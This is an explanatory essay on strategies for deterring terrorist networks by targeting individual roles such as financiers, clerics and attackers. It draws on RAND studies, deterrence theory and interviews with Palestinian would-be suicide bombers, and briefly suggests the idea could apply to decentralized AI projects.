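# Deterring terrorist networks role by role, and how the idea applies to decentralized AI projects

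## What does it mean to deter a network one role at a time?

Deterring a terrorist network role by role means threatening the individual people it depends on, each with the loss of something that person values. American strategists took up the idea after September 11, 2001, when nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's jihadist organization, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. The hijackers had accepted their deaths, so a threat to punish them afterwards would not have deterred them. But other people had recruited, trained and funded them, and many of those people intended to go on living, so threats might have deterred them.

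A role is a job that the network needs someone to do, such as raising money or recruiting. A stake is anything the person in that job values that a threat could put at risk, such as liberty, wealth, or standing among neighbors. Stakes differ from role to role, so a threat that fails to deter one member may deter another. The same reasoning could apply to any loose network without a headquarters to threaten, including projects that train or run AI models on computers belonging to many separate owners.

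### The basic terms

Deterrence is getting someone to refrain from an act by making them expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. A patrol car deters a driver who wants to speed but slows down on seeing it. Knopf (2008), in *Wrestling with Deterrence*, a study of American strategy after 2001, uses a similar definition that deliberately does not require military force. The other party only has to anticipate bad consequences, so a threat to freeze a bank account counts as much as a threat to bomb a city.

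The expectation can come about in two ways. Deterrence by punishment is a threat to harm something a person values if they act. For example, a government announces that it will imprison anyone who sends money to a bomber, and a merchant who was considering it decides not to. Deterrence by denial persuades a person that the act will probably fail. Engineers put concrete barriers around an embassy, and a cell planning a truck bomb gives up because the truck would not reach the wall.

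Influence is a broader term that includes deterrence, persuasion and inducement. A government that offers a fighter an amnesty and a job if he goes home is influencing him without threatening him. Incapacitation makes a person unable to act, whatever they decide, as when police arrest a bomb-maker.

One act can both incapacitate and deter. Arresting a bomb-maker incapacitates him, and it may also deter his cousin, who was thinking of taking over the workshop. Only the effect on the cousin is deterrence, because he chose not to act, while the bomb-maker had no choice. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, applies the same distinction to whole groups. Fighting to defeat a group is not itself deterrence, though a government can try, during the fight, to deter the group from acquiring chemical or nuclear weapons.

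### The claim that terrorists are beyond deterrence

In 2001 and 2002 many officials and commentators held that deterrence would not work against terrorists. Some said that terrorists were irrational and would not consider the consequences of their actions, a claim that Trager and Zagorcheva (2005), in *Deterring Terrorism*, found more often in the popular press than elsewhere. Others pointed to terrorists' readiness to die. Knopf reports that John Bolton, then an under secretary of state, said that people willing to fly airplanes into buildings were "not going to be deterred by anything". Terrorists were also hard to find, and a network without a territory had no "return address" for retaliation. President George W. Bush made this last point to graduating cadets at West Point in June 2002, where he defined deterrence as the promise of massive retaliation against nations. Deterrence in that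 sense could hardly apply to a network that had no nation. In September 2002 the White House wrote in its National Security Strategy that traditional concepts of deterrence would not work against an enemy whose soldiers seek martyrdom and whose best protection is statelessness. The Congressional Research Service, in *International Terrorism*, described the result as an announced shift from deterrence to preemption, or striking first.

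### The RAND study

Bolton was talking about people who fly airplanes into buildings, but others drew a conclusion about terrorists in general. Davis and Jenkins (2002) distinguished between the two in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*. They wrote for RAND, a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Anthony Tether, the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had asked for a six-month project on deterring terrorism, which RAND carried out jointly with the Institute for Defense Analyses. The two teams were to identify what members of al-Qaeda held dear and how the United States could put those things at risk. American nuclear planners had asked the same question about Soviet leaders during the Cold War, starting in the mid-1970s, and had considered targeting the Communist Party's means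 of control as well as missiles.

Davis and Jenkins thought it a mistake to treat al-Qaeda as a single entity. They described a system and sorted the people in it into classes:

- top leaders
- lieutenants
- foot soldiers
- recruiters
- external suppliers and facilitators, among them financiers and logisticians (people who supply transport, documents, weapons, shelter or technical help)
- heads of states that support the group
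- sources of moral and religious support, such as clerics who preach hatred in neighborhood mosques
- the parts of the population from which the group draws recruits and among which it finds shelter

Davis and Jenkins base the argument on a contrast between two of these classes. They thought that killing or imprisoning bin Laden himself offered the most promise. He probably saw himself as a prophet and may have felt he had nothing to lose. But at least some of the wealthy Arabs who financed him lived comfortably at home, with money, family and prestige, and a threat to any of these might make them stop. Davis and Jenkins thought the same was true of most people in the system, to different degrees and at different times. This is an inference from what such men had to lose, and in drawing the contrast they cite no financier who stopped paying because someone threatened him.

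From this, Davis and Jenkins derived the working rule that an analyst should ask whom a given measure might influence, to do or refrain from doing what, and under what circumstances. They considered the question of whether the United States can deter al-Qaeda too coarse to be useful, though they answered that it obviously cannot. Under their rule, an analyst could investigate, for example, whether a merchant in the Persian Gulf might stop giving to a charity that passes money to al-Qaeda once his own government has frozen a business partner's accounts. The rule also allows for people to change. Davis and Jenkins remarked that "No" may only mean "Not today", something police and intelligence officers have long relied on.

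Davis and Jenkins had a second reason for looking beyond the leadership. Some terrorists, they argued, live for the action or for a religious mission, and will change their stated goals so they can continue. Others have practical political aims and stop once they achieve them. Davis and Jenkins put bin Laden and his circle in the first group and many people in the wider al-Qaeda system in the second. If they were right, threats and offers are both more likely to influence people further from the top.

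They divided the system by role, but also in other ways. For example, they followed a recruit's path from disaffection through exposure to radical ideas, recruitment and training camp, then back into ordinary life until the order to attack. At each stage they looked for a point where a government could intervene. Their example was the destruction of the Afghan training camps, which disrupted training and warned other governments against hosting camps.

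### What each role could lose

Davis and Jenkins gathered the role-by-role reasoning into a single table. In compact form it runs as follows.

| Role | What its holders value | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Power; the cause; family, tribe and brotherhood | Turn them against each other with disinformation; convince them that attacking the United States harms their cause; raise operational risks; get governments to withhold rewards and privileges from families and to put economic pressure on the leaders |
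| Foot soldiers | The cause and excitement; family, tribe and brotherhood | Raise operational risks; show through repeated successes that the cause is a dead end; the same measures on families |
| Financiers | The cause; wealth, power and life; family, tribe and brotherhood | Discredit the cause within Islam and society; bring about loss of wealth, prison, death and dishonor; the same measures on families |
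| Logisticians | No separate entry | Bring about prison, death and dishonor |
| State supporters | Power; their own political goals | Selected strikes and incursions; military, political and economic sanctions; convince them that attacks on the United States harm their cause; offer other ways to reach their goals |
| Populations | Survival; bitterness and blame; the cause | Offer hope through a peace process, aid and liberalization; widen the range of views that people hear; remind them of American strength |
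| Religious leaders | Power and status; personal and family welfare | Discredit, warn and monitor them; cut off funds; bring about prison, death and dishonor; stop benefits to families |

Only part of the right-hand column is deterrence. Prison for a financier is a punishment, and raising operational risks is mostly denial. Aid and a peace process are inducements. Discrediting a cleric is delegitimization, which means weakening the religious, moral or political justification for an act. The entry for logisticians is ambiguous, because imprisoning a forger incapacitates that person but deters other forgers only if they hear of the sentence and expect the same.

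The table also has no rows for recruiters and lieutenants, although both appear in the list of actors. Davis and Jenkins thought the rows below the leaders were too straightforward to need discussion, except for the question of families. So the table lists threats and offers that an analyst could think of, but it includes no evidence about which ones work and no estimate of how easily a network could replace the person in each role.

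Davis and Jenkins disagreed with the many people who had suggested threatening terrorists' relatives as though that were simple and moral. They proposed that governments stop the rewards that families commonly received and, as a further step, withhold privileges such as travel and business relationships, though they conceded that this further step was perhaps unfair. Fisher (2007) took such moral concerns much further in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, accepting that deterrence might work in theory against the elements of a terrorist organization but arguing that the policies it would require conflict directly with core American values.

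### The authors' own doubts

Davis and Jenkins set out to describe a framework for deterrence but ended by calling the concept "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. One problem was that deterrence ordinarily implies a bargain in which each side holds back if the other does. The United States meant to destroy al-Qaeda, and al-Qaeda knew it, so no such bargain was possible. Davis and Jenkins also concluded from earlier campaigns that success required crushing the current threat and then changing the conditions that would otherwise bring it back, and a theory based only on threats does not cover the second step.

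They therefore preferred the term "influence" and ranked ways to exert it on a ladder of increasing violence. At the bottom, a government co-opts people, offers them inducements or argues with them. Higher up, it issues threats, raises the risks of an operation and defeats attacks. At the top, it crushes one group to deter others later. The new term solves the problem they had, but it covers nearly everything a government might do about terrorism, from job offers to full-scale war, so it is hard to say what result would count against the approach.

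Davis and Jenkins did not see in al-Qaeda what military planners call a "center of gravity", the one point whose loss brings down the rest, though they allowed that bin Laden's death might matter a great deal. They recommended putting pressure on every vulnerable part at once, with soldiers, police, diplomats and financial officials each doing different work. They also admitted that the United States lacked the information for a finely tuned strategy. That is somewhat at odds with the table, since tailoring a threat to a role requires knowing what the people in it care about.

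Davis and Jenkins's most practical caution was about who would carry out the threats. They wrote that identifying ways to apply pressure was the easy part. Many of the firm measures would fall to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and other governments in the region, and Davis and Jenkins did not know whether those governments would act, or act reasonably. European allies had begun crackdowns soon after September 11, and Egypt and Pakistan were following, but reports about Saudi cooperation differed widely. An American threat to take a Riyadh financier's fortune is only believable if the Saudi government seems willing to carry it out. They also did not think resolve was enough, noting that Israel had been strong and relentless for years and its deterrence had not succeeded.

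### From study to policy

Davis had worked out early versions of the actor list for *Making the Nation Safer*, a 2002 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. In *Discouraging Terrorism* (2002), a separate council panel took up nearly the same question that DARPA had put to RAND. Unlike RAND, the panel declined to publish a list of what terrorists value with a matching list of threats, which it judged would be irresponsible. It reasoned that terrorists keep their motives secret, that outsiders have to guess them from targets and public statements, and that what terrorists value changes with their opportunities and leaders.

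The panel also argued that a threat can deter only if it reaches the adversary unambiguously, promises real pain, and is believed. It thought that threats against contemporary terrorists met these conditions imperfectly, if at all. Like Davis and Jenkins at RAND, the panel doubted that terrorists were a single actor, and it described them as a "diverse coalition of people". Davis and Jenkins saw this variety as an opportunity, but the panel thought it could make a threat fail by leaving unclear whom one is threatening. The panel's doubts apply most to leaders and committed fighters, whose motives are obscure, since it is much easier to infer that a rich merchant values his fortune.

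American policy already contained pieces of the role-by-role idea. The White House promised in its July 2002 National Strategy for Homeland Security to pursue people and organizations that knowingly fund terrorists or give them logistical help. Knopf examined 22 Bush administration strategy documents issued up to March 2008 and found that all but one mentioned deterrence. The exception was the 2003 counterterrorism strategy, and the White House added deterrence to the next version, the *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism* (2006).

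Two other documents of 2006 brought official language closer to the RAND rule. In February the Pentagon announced a move from "one size fits all" deterrence to "tailored deterrence" in its Quadrennial Defense Review, a periodic statement of defense strategy. In December military planners called for plans to deter adversary X from taking action Y under circumstances Z. This is very nearly what Davis and Jenkins had asked for, though the planners may not have read them. But the official tailoring was coarser. The Pentagon review treated terrorist networks as a single category of adversary, alongside rogue powers and near-peer competitors, and did not tailor deterrence to the people inside a network.

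Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, was by then working on the subject at the Pentagon. In 2005 he wrote the first US government strategy for deterring terrorist networks, according to *Deterrence 2.0*, a set of interviews (Manea, 2011). He and Barry Pavel, a Pentagon official, also prepared a briefing for the rest of the government, in which they argued that economic, diplomatic, military, political and psychological measures could together deter terrorist groups. This account of the briefing comes from *Counterstrike*, a book by the *New York Times* reporters Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker, which Kroenig and Pavel quote in the Atlantic Council's *Deterrence for the post-9/11 era*.

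The public heard of the effort in March 2008, when the *New York Times* reported that officials had spent several years looking for other kinds of "territory" that extremists value. The blogger Abu Muqawama (2008), in *Deterring Terror*, at first thought this the most ridiculous thing he had ever heard, but found it less crazy as he read on. Knopf objected that the newspaper had described as a revival something the administration had never given up. The political scientist Daniel Drezner objected to the word "deterrence". In a passage reproduced in The Glittering Eye's *Developments in U. S. Strategy in War on Terror*, he wrote that deterrence would mean al-Qaeda held back for fear of retaliation, whereas American officials were merely making attacks less likely to succeed. Drezner was right about one of his examples, the interruption of supplies, which is incapacitation. His objection is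 weaker for another, the confusion that officials hoped to sow among plotters. If plotters drop an attack because the confusion convinces them it will fail, that is deterrence by denial.

Kroenig had no such doubts about the results. He told Manea in an interview that deterrence does work against terrorism, and that there were "innumerable instances" of terrorists calling off attacks at the last minute because they feared failure or a harsh response. Schmitt and Shanker told Manea that interviews with captured suspects and intercepted messages supported the same conclusion. Both statements concern attacks that plotters delayed or abandoned, so they support the claim that denial, and perhaps punishment, can deter at the point of attack. They don't show whether any financier or cleric ever withdrew under threat.

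In *How to Deter Terrorism*, an article for a wider audience, Kroenig and Pavel (2012) answered the claim that terrorists are irrational and will accept any consequence. They pointed out that many of a network's most important members are not suicide bombers but state sponsors, financiers, logisticians, radical clerics and even some leaders. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Probing for Soft Spots in a Terrorist's Irrational Armor*, which quotes the passage, mocks them for writing elsewhere that would-be terrorists might choose "a different career path". The phrase suits a forger or a money-changer well enough, though it sounds odd for a suicide bomber.

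## When will a threat deter the person in a given role?

A person can have a lot to lose and still ignore a threat. A merchant who funds a bomber may believe nobody will trace the money, or expect the government to ruin him even if he stops paying. The political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva set out the conditions under which a threat would deter him.

### The conditions

Deterrence of any kind works only if the person understands the threat and gives enough weight to costs and benefits when deciding. They do not have to be fully rational. Trager and Zagorcheva quote the deterrence theorist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1979 that the theory requires much less.

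Deterrence by punishment has further conditions:

- The state can reach something the person values.
- The person values it more than what they expect to gain from the act.
- The person believes that the state will carry out the threat if they act.
- The person believes that the state will hold back if they do not act.

A government can usually reach a rich merchant's fortune, and he probably values it more than another bombing. Whether a threat to his fortune deters him then depends on what he has heard and believes.

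Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, argues that deterrence rarely works in secret. In his view, the United States had never credibly threatened al-Qaeda before September 11, so the attacks were not a failure of deterrence. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998, President Clinton fired cruise missiles at sites in Afghanistan and Sudan, which Wilner thinks conveyed little more than disinterest. Trager and Zagorcheva note that the United States retaliated militarily only three times for about 2,400 anti-American incidents between 1983 and 1998. In a 2005 speech that Knopf quotes, Vice President Dick Cheney similarly said terrorists had come to believe they could strike America "without paying any price".

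This account assumes that bin Laden would have feared a harsher response. Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that some terrorists want to provoke retaliation, because it turns moderates against the retaliating state. A stronger threat would only encourage someone who thinks that way.

People judge a threat partly by what the state did last time. In 1985 hijackers seized the *Achille Lauro*, a cruise ship. The Italian authorities released the leader of the group responsible, and Trager and Zagorcheva blame Washington's unwillingness to accept the diplomatic damage of pressing Italy. Catching one man may not have seemed worth a quarrel with an ally, but it may be if letting him go teaches others that they can escape too. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore think that a government trying to deter should sometimes pursue the culprits harder than one that only wants to bring them to justice.

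Trager and Zagorcheva define deterrence as a threat combined with an offer, the state's promise to hold back. The offer is easy to overlook, and they use a Cold War example to show why that is dangerous. Extra nuclear weapons may weaken deterrence, even though they seem to make a threat more frightening, because they may tempt their owner to strike first. The other side then has less reason to believe that restraint will keep it safe, and more reason to strike first itself. Sin makes a similar point about terrorists, that the state must show them an alternative that is better from their own point of view.

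### The decision as an inequality

Trager and Zagorcheva give a rule for when a threat will stop someone at a particular stage of a plot. Written as an inequality, the threat deters when:

**chance of detection × cost of punishment > chance of success × value of success**

Every quantity is the person's own estimate. If the police secretly double their surveillance, the real chance of detection rises, but the increase deters nobody.

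In an invented example, a plotter values a successful attack at 100 and would count punishment as a loss of 40. He puts the chance of detection at 0.3 throughout the plot. He gives the attack a 0.1 chance of success early on, when the group has no weapons or trained attackers, and a 0.5 chance once it has both.

| Stage | Expected cost of punishment | Expected value of success | Does the threat deter him? |
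|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | Yes |
| Late | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | No |

At the late stage even certain detection would not stop him, because a sure loss of 40 is still less than 50. If the chance of detection stayed at 0.3, the punishment would have to be a loss of more than 166, and the state may have no punishment that severe. Wilner quotes the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who caution that the theory implies some conceivable punishment would deter, but not that any feasible one will.

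Trager and Zagorcheva want states to punish the first steps of a plot. The September 11 plotters spent years arranging money, visas, housing and flight lessons, and each step gave the authorities a chance to find them. Someone willing to die in an attack that is sure to succeed may be unwilling to start one that will probably fail.

Early steps are often the hardest to detect, which weakens the argument, as Trager and Zagorcheva partly concede. If the plotter in the example thinks his early chance of being caught is 0.2 instead of 0.3, his expected cost falls to 8 and he goes ahead, as he would at any chance below 0.25. Early threats therefore work best against steps that leave traces, such as a bank transfer or a visa application, and worst against conversations among friends. For this reason, Trager and Zagorcheva advise states to look for stages that are easy to detect as well as early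 ones.

A person's role matters because it can affect how much he values a successful attack. Suppose a financier faces the same risks as the plotter but values success at only 20. By the same arithmetic, his expected gain even at the late stage is 10, which is less than 12, so the threat still deters him. A commander who values success at 200 expects to gain 20 at the early stage, so the threat doesn't deter him even then.

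The inequality leaves out what a person loses by doing nothing. Wilner takes this point from Gary Schaub, who argued that some people do not see inaction as neutral. A recruiter who quits may lose his income, his friends and his reputation for courage. If he faces the plotter's early-stage odds and would lose 5 by quitting, adding that 5 brings the right-hand side to 15, which exceeds 12, so the threat no longer deters him. If an offer of work or protection removed this loss, the same threat would deter him again.

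The inequality also treats doubling the punishment as equivalent to doubling the chance of detection, which may be wrong. Sin cites a 2023 paper by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues whose title reports that increased arrests and convictions deter terrorism but sentence length does not. If that holds generally, a government should try to catch more financiers before it lengthens their sentences.

No analyst can measure what an attack is worth to a cleric or a forger, so the rule is better for comparing roles and stages than for predicting what one person will do. Davis, who co-wrote the RAND study, later tried to make such comparisons more rigorous in *Toward an Analytic Basis for Influence Strategy in Counterterrorism* (2012), modeling how terrorist groups make decisions and why individuals take part to find the people and processes most open to influence.

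### Four categories of motivation

Some people value success so highly that no threat to their liberty or property will stop them. To account for such people, Trager and Zagorcheva sort terrorist groups, and the elements within them, into four categories using two scales. One is motivation, which they define as how much people value their political goals compared with things like life, liberty, property and social standing. The other is whether the deterring state could accommodate some of those goals.

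| | The state could accommodate some goals | The state could accommodate none |
|---|---|---|
| **Less motivated** | Threaten life, liberty, property or standing | Threaten life, liberty, property or standing |
| **Highly motivated** | Threaten the political goals, and offer to leave some within reach | No lasting deterrence by punishment, though perhaps a pause |

Deterrence by denial can help in all four categories, because guards and barriers lower an attack's chance of success. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that these defenses help even when attackers pick less protected buildings instead, as they did in the 1998 embassy bombings. Terrorists, they reason, would have been more strongly motivated if they could have struck more valuable targets just as easily. Some analysts had thought the bombings showed that such defenses were futile.

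A financier and a commander in the same network may belong in different rows of the table. Ordinary threats of prison and ruin may be enough to deter the financier. For the commander, Trager and Zagorcheva propose threatening the cause. They argue that most groups on the American terrorist list care mainly about a local conflict in which the United States has little stake. The United States can offer to stay out of that conflict if the group refuses to help al-Qaeda, and threaten to back the group's local enemy if it does help. Their main test case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist group in the Philippines.

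A threat to the cause has two advantages over a threat to the person. The state can carry out much of it without finding anyone, for example by sending aid to the government the group is fighting. It is also more painful to people whose strong commitment makes them indifferent to prison.

The state must be able to take back what it offers. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that releasing captured fighters usually does not meet this condition, because highly motivated fighters do not fear capture, so the threat of rearrest gives the state no leverage over them. Staying out of a local war is an offer the state can take back, since it can enter the war later. A concession may also lead other groups to demand one for themselves.

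This kind of bargain suits a role-by-role approach less well than threats of prison do. A forger can decide to stop forging passports, but he cannot accept limited autonomy on behalf of a separatist movement. Only people who can make commitments for the group can accept such an offer, so threats to the cause mostly have to work through its leaders.

Trager and Zagorcheva thought that few groups are highly motivated and have no outcome that both they and the state would accept. For the United States, they thought only parts of the al-Qaeda network fit this description. Such a group may still pause its attacks while it prepares a larger one. Trager and Zagorcheva call this "temporary deterrence" and warn that it can make a government complacent, although the government can also use the pause to go after the group.

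### Destroying an enemy and deterring it

For a threat to deter, the state must credibly offer to hold back if the target complies. Davis and Jenkins thought the United States could not do this with al-Qaeda. Wilner explains their objection by asking whether al-Qaeda's leaders could believe that the United States and its allies would stop hunting them if the group gave up terrorism.

In the invented example, suppose the plotter thinks he has a 0.3 chance of being caught and punished if he continues the plot, and a 0.25 chance if he stays at home, because the state is after him anyway. Stopping lowers his expected punishment by only 0.05 × 40, or 2. Even at the early stage, this is less than the 10 he expects to gain by continuing, so the threat no longer deters him.

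Goldman (2015), in *Navigating Deterrence*, describes something similar in Libya. In March 2011 President Barack Obama threatened military action to stop the country's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, from massacring civilians in Benghazi. But about two weeks earlier Obama had said that Qaddafi must leave power, and the United Nations had referred Libya to the International Criminal Court. Goldman thinks this may have convinced Qaddafi that he could only fight to the end or surrender unconditionally. This broke Thomas Schelling's rule that violence used to coerce must be "avoidable by accommodation". Schelling was an economist who helped found deterrence theory. Knopf had earlier made the same complaint about the Bush administration, arguing that its talk of preemption and regime change undercut its efforts to deter attacks.

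In *Fencing in Warfare* (2013), Wilner gave two answers to the objection. One is that a state can threaten many people besides those it is trying to destroy. This seems right, but for a threat to deter a merchant who funds the network, he has to believe that the state will leave him alone if he stops. If prosecutors are likely to charge him for the money he gave last year, he gains less by stopping, and his position becomes more like the hunted commander's.

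Wilner's other answer is intra-war deterrence, which means deterring an enemy from particular acts while continuing to fight it. Trager and Zagorcheva cite the Second World War as a parallel between states, since both sides refrained from using chemical weapons against each other. Their example involving a terrorist group is the conflict between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon in the hope of breaking Hezbollah, and about 400,000 people fled north. The bombardment did not stop Hezbollah's rockets or its attacks on Israeli forces in Lebanon. The two sides then reached an agreement, brokered by the American secretary of state Warren Christopher, that Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel and that Israel and its Lebanese ally would not attack Lebanese civilians. Writing almost a decade later, Trager and Zagorcheva judged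 that the agreement had generally held.

In Sin's terms, the agreement deterred a tactic and not a strategy, since Hezbollah kept fighting but limited where and whom it attacked. Because the agreement was with a whole organization, it is weak evidence of what would deter a particular bomb-maker or courier.

The arrangement broke down in 2006, when Hezbollah seized Israeli soldiers on the border and Israel responded with a month-long war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that if he had known the capture would lead to such a war, the group "would definitely not have done it". Wilner concludes that Israel had not made clear how its red lines had changed. Nasrallah had good reason to say he had not expected the war, because he had just led Lebanon into ruin, but his remark at least fits Wilner's view that a clearer warning might have worked.

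### People already on a wanted list

Wilner's answers help less with someone the state has already named. In October 2007, American and Afghan forces put up posters and billboards across Afghanistan with the names and pictures of a dozen mid-level insurgents, offering between $20,000 and $200,000 for information leading to their capture or death. The state could spare a merchant, but that doesn't help one of these insurgents, whose picture remains on the billboards even if he stays at home for a month.

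Intra-war deterrence could influence a commander already on a target list if the state hunted some people harder than others according to what they did. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest something similar for groups: a state with limited resources could threaten to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous, giving each a reason to be a little less violent than the others. They want the list of priority targets to stay fluid, so that groups not on it still feel threatened. Applied to individuals, this approach would give the commander a reason to avoid the worst attacks, but only if he had seen the state ease its pursuit of others who held back.

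He would have a stronger reason to stop if doing so could get him off the list. General David Petraeus, who commanded American forces in Iraq, distinguished "reconcilable" insurgents, whom the United States might persuade to stop fighting, from "irreconcilables", whom it had to pursue relentlessly. Goldman treats this as an official version of dividing networks into people whom threats can influence and people whom the state can only stop. The distinction offers a way off the list to an insurgent who can still be counted as reconcilable, but someone whom the state has finally classed as irreconcilable has nothing to gain by stopping.

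The threat of being put on a list stops deterring a person once the state has listed them, unless the state is also willing to remove names. Listing can still deter people who are not yet on the list. Wilner, for example, hoped that the campaign in Afghanistan would make foot soldiers less keen on promotion, since a leader could expect a short life in hiding.

### Delegitimization

Another kind of pressure, which Wilner calls deterrence by delegitimization, does not depend on a promise from the state. In his definition, which Goldman quotes, it aims to make the challenger less likely to achieve his goals, by "attacking the legitimacy of the beliefs that inform his behavior". For instance, a respected scholar might argue that Islamic law forbids suicide bombing. If potential recruits and donors agree, a group that uses the tactic becomes weaker, and its leaders may drop it to avoid losing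 more of them.

In the inequality, this mainly reduces the right-hand side. An attack that disgusts the attacker's own community is worth less to him, even if he expects the state to kill him whatever he does. But the reduction may have to be very large. In the invented example, the hunted plotter saves only 2 by stopping, so at the early stage the value of success would have to fall from 100 to below 20 before he gave up.

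Whether this counts as deterrence depends on the definition. Trager and Zagorcheva require the deterring state to impose the penalty itself, and they treat winning people over as persuasion. On that view, a recruit who decides that bombing is a sin was persuaded rather than deterred. Wilner prefers a broader definition and thinks Davis and Jenkins made deterrence look useless by defining it too narrowly. A group that still believes in bombing but stops for fear of losing its supporters is closer to being deterred in the ordinary sense, although the penalty would come from its supporters rather than the state.

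Wilner's examples show that terrorists care about legitimacy, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders can use it to stop them. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second in command, rebuked Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its branch in Iraq, for alienating Muslims with his brutality. Both men still cared about public opinion while they were being hunted. But when Zarqawi's group bombed hotels in Amman in 2005 and killed about 60 people, most of them Muslims, he responded to the outrage by justifying the attack. Zawahiri also reportedly called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003, but because it would look feeble after September 11, not because it would be wrong. Saudi Arabia revoked bin Laden's citizenship in 1994, froze his assets and induced his brother Bakr to denounce him on behalf of the family, but he still attacked the United States in 2001.

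## Are suicide attackers really beyond deterrence?

The case for threatening financiers and clerics begins with the assumption that the attacker cannot be deterred. The political scientist Robert Pape stated this assumption broadly in a passage that Trager and Zagorcheva quote, writing that many terrorists are willing to die and so are "not deterred by fear of punishment or of anything else".

A person who accepts death may still not want to die for nothing, or may worry about what will happen to his parents. So it helps to ask separately whether attackers fear death, whether they fear failure, and whether they value anything else that a state could threaten.

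### Fear of death

*Making Palestinian “Martyrdom Operations”/“Suicide Attacks”* (2009), by Merari, Fighel and colleagues, reports on a study from 2002 to 2005, during the Palestinian uprising called the Second Intifada. Specialists on Palestinian society interviewed 15 Palestinians who had agreed to blow themselves up but survived, and 14 organizers, who recruited attackers, equipped them and sent them out. The organizers belonged to the armed groups Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and Fatah, and together had prepared 52 successful or attempted attacks. The interviews were in Arabic, and the researchers compared many of the answers with indictments and court verdicts.

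Two-thirds of the would-be attackers said they had hesitated after volunteering or agreeing. The organizers insisted that hesitation was rare or unknown. But Merari and colleagues went through the organizers' indictments and found that 36 percent of the 61 people these organizers had prepared abandoned the mission.

One of those who turned back, whom the researchers call Rafik, had volunteered and threatened to go to another group when his own kept him waiting. On the day of the attack he set out determined, but lost his nerve halfway and decided to go home. His partner, Ali, said he began to hesitate "from the minute I put on the explosive belt" and thought about his body being blown to pieces.

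The organizers are a useful comparison with the attackers because they shared the same cause and readily accepted other dangers. Nine of the 14 said frankly that they would not carry out a suicide attack. "I am willing to fight but not to die in a suicide attack," one told the interviewers. The other five said they were willing in principle but had more important work to do as commanders. Since only a few of the world's 2,937 suicide bombers between 1981 and 2008 acted alone, nearly every attack involved someone who intended to survive.

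The fifteen survivors are a small and possibly unusual group. People who completed their attacks may have been more determined than those who survived, and a prisoner may find it easier to tell an Israeli researcher that he had doubts. Merari partly answered this in a press interview reproduced in *New study delves inside suicide bombers* (2010), where he pointed out that some of his subjects had reached the target and pressed the switch, but the bomb failed. The count of 61 is better evidence because it doesn't depend on who survived, but it covers only organizers whom Israel had caught. Those who escaped may have chosen their recruits more carefully.

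Merari and colleagues also reported that 40 percent of the would-be attackers they tested had some suicidal tendencies, mostly mild. Araj (2012) disputed this in *Are Suicide Bombers Suicidal?*, questioning whether the sample was representative and whether the interviewers and the setting affected the answers. He also drew contrary evidence from interviews with bombers' immediate families. The dispute matters for deterrence because someone who wants to die for personal reasons may not care much whether the attack achieves anything.

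The evidence of hesitation is more reliable than the diagnosis, and it is enough to reject the idea that suicide attackers in general do not fear death. But a state can make very little use of that fear to threaten them. Rafik and Ali, for example, were afraid of the bomb, but no Israeli threat had caused their fear.

### Fear of failure

Davis and Jenkins thought that terrorists find dying in a failed mission less appealing than dying in a spectacular success, so guards and barriers might deter someone whom no punishment would.

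This is less true of some attackers than of others. Merari and colleagues describe two volunteers whom an organizer sent to attack inside Israel. One set off his bomb in a house at the edge of a small village, killing a 65-year-old grandmother and injuring three of her grandchildren. The other entered a village grocery early in the morning and killed the owner, who was alone. Organizers usually told attackers to find a crowd, but neither man seems to have looked for one. Merari and colleagues infer that both mainly wanted to die. Better protection for restaurants and buses would not have discouraged either man, though it might not have been needed against them, since neither tried to reach such a target.

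Asked what determined whether they launched an attack, all 14 organizers, by contrast, stressed practical needs: explosives, a candidate, and a way to reach the target past curfews and roadblocks. Half added that they timed attacks to respond to Israeli actions, so motive mattered too. All 14 said accessibility was a primary consideration in choosing a target. Hamas organizers worked more slowly than the others, at 0.38 attacks a month against 0.58 for Islamic Jihad and 0.50 for Fatah, but their ratio of successes to failures was more than five times as high. Merari and colleagues attribute the slower pace to more careful preparation.

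The attackers also varied in ability. *Human Capital and the Productivity of Suicide Bombers* (Benmelech and Berrebi, 2007) examines the biographies of Palestinian bombers and the results of their attacks. Older and better-educated bombers were less likely to fail and more likely to cause heavy casualties, and the organizations tended to send them against more important targets. This is what one would expect from organizers who wanted results and had few capable recruits. Such organizers risk wasting their best recruits if they send them against well-guarded buildings.

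Security measures also limit whom an organizer can use. Almost all of the organizers preferred someone who had never belonged to the group, because Israeli intelligence might know its members. One wanted a serious and mature person whose looks and behavior would get him into Israel. A checkpoint therefore rules out some recruits who are willing to die. Organizers have reason to fear failure regardless of how attackers feel about it, and they usually choose the city and decide whether anyone goes.

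### The four beliefs behind a martyr's decision

That leaves the other things an attacker may value. Davis and Jenkins drew a diagram in which a person's willingness to become a martyr depends on four beliefs:

- certainty that the act is right
- profound dismay at the future he expects if nobody acts
- belief in a heavenly reward
- belief that his loved ones will benefit, or at least not suffer unreasonably

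They suggested that a government might weaken these beliefs through broadcasts, local clerics, statements by respected Muslim leaders or actions against relatives, but they did not test this. The Palestinian interviews allow a partial test, although Merari and colleagues did not design them as one.

Israel clearly affected the belief about loved ones. Candidates worried a great deal that the army would demolish their families' homes, and one, Ramzi, gave this as one of his reasons for turning back. The organizers knew about this worry and promised to rebuild the houses, which worked against Israel's influence. Ramzi had also thought of his widowed mother's grief, which would have troubled him even if Israel had never demolished a house.

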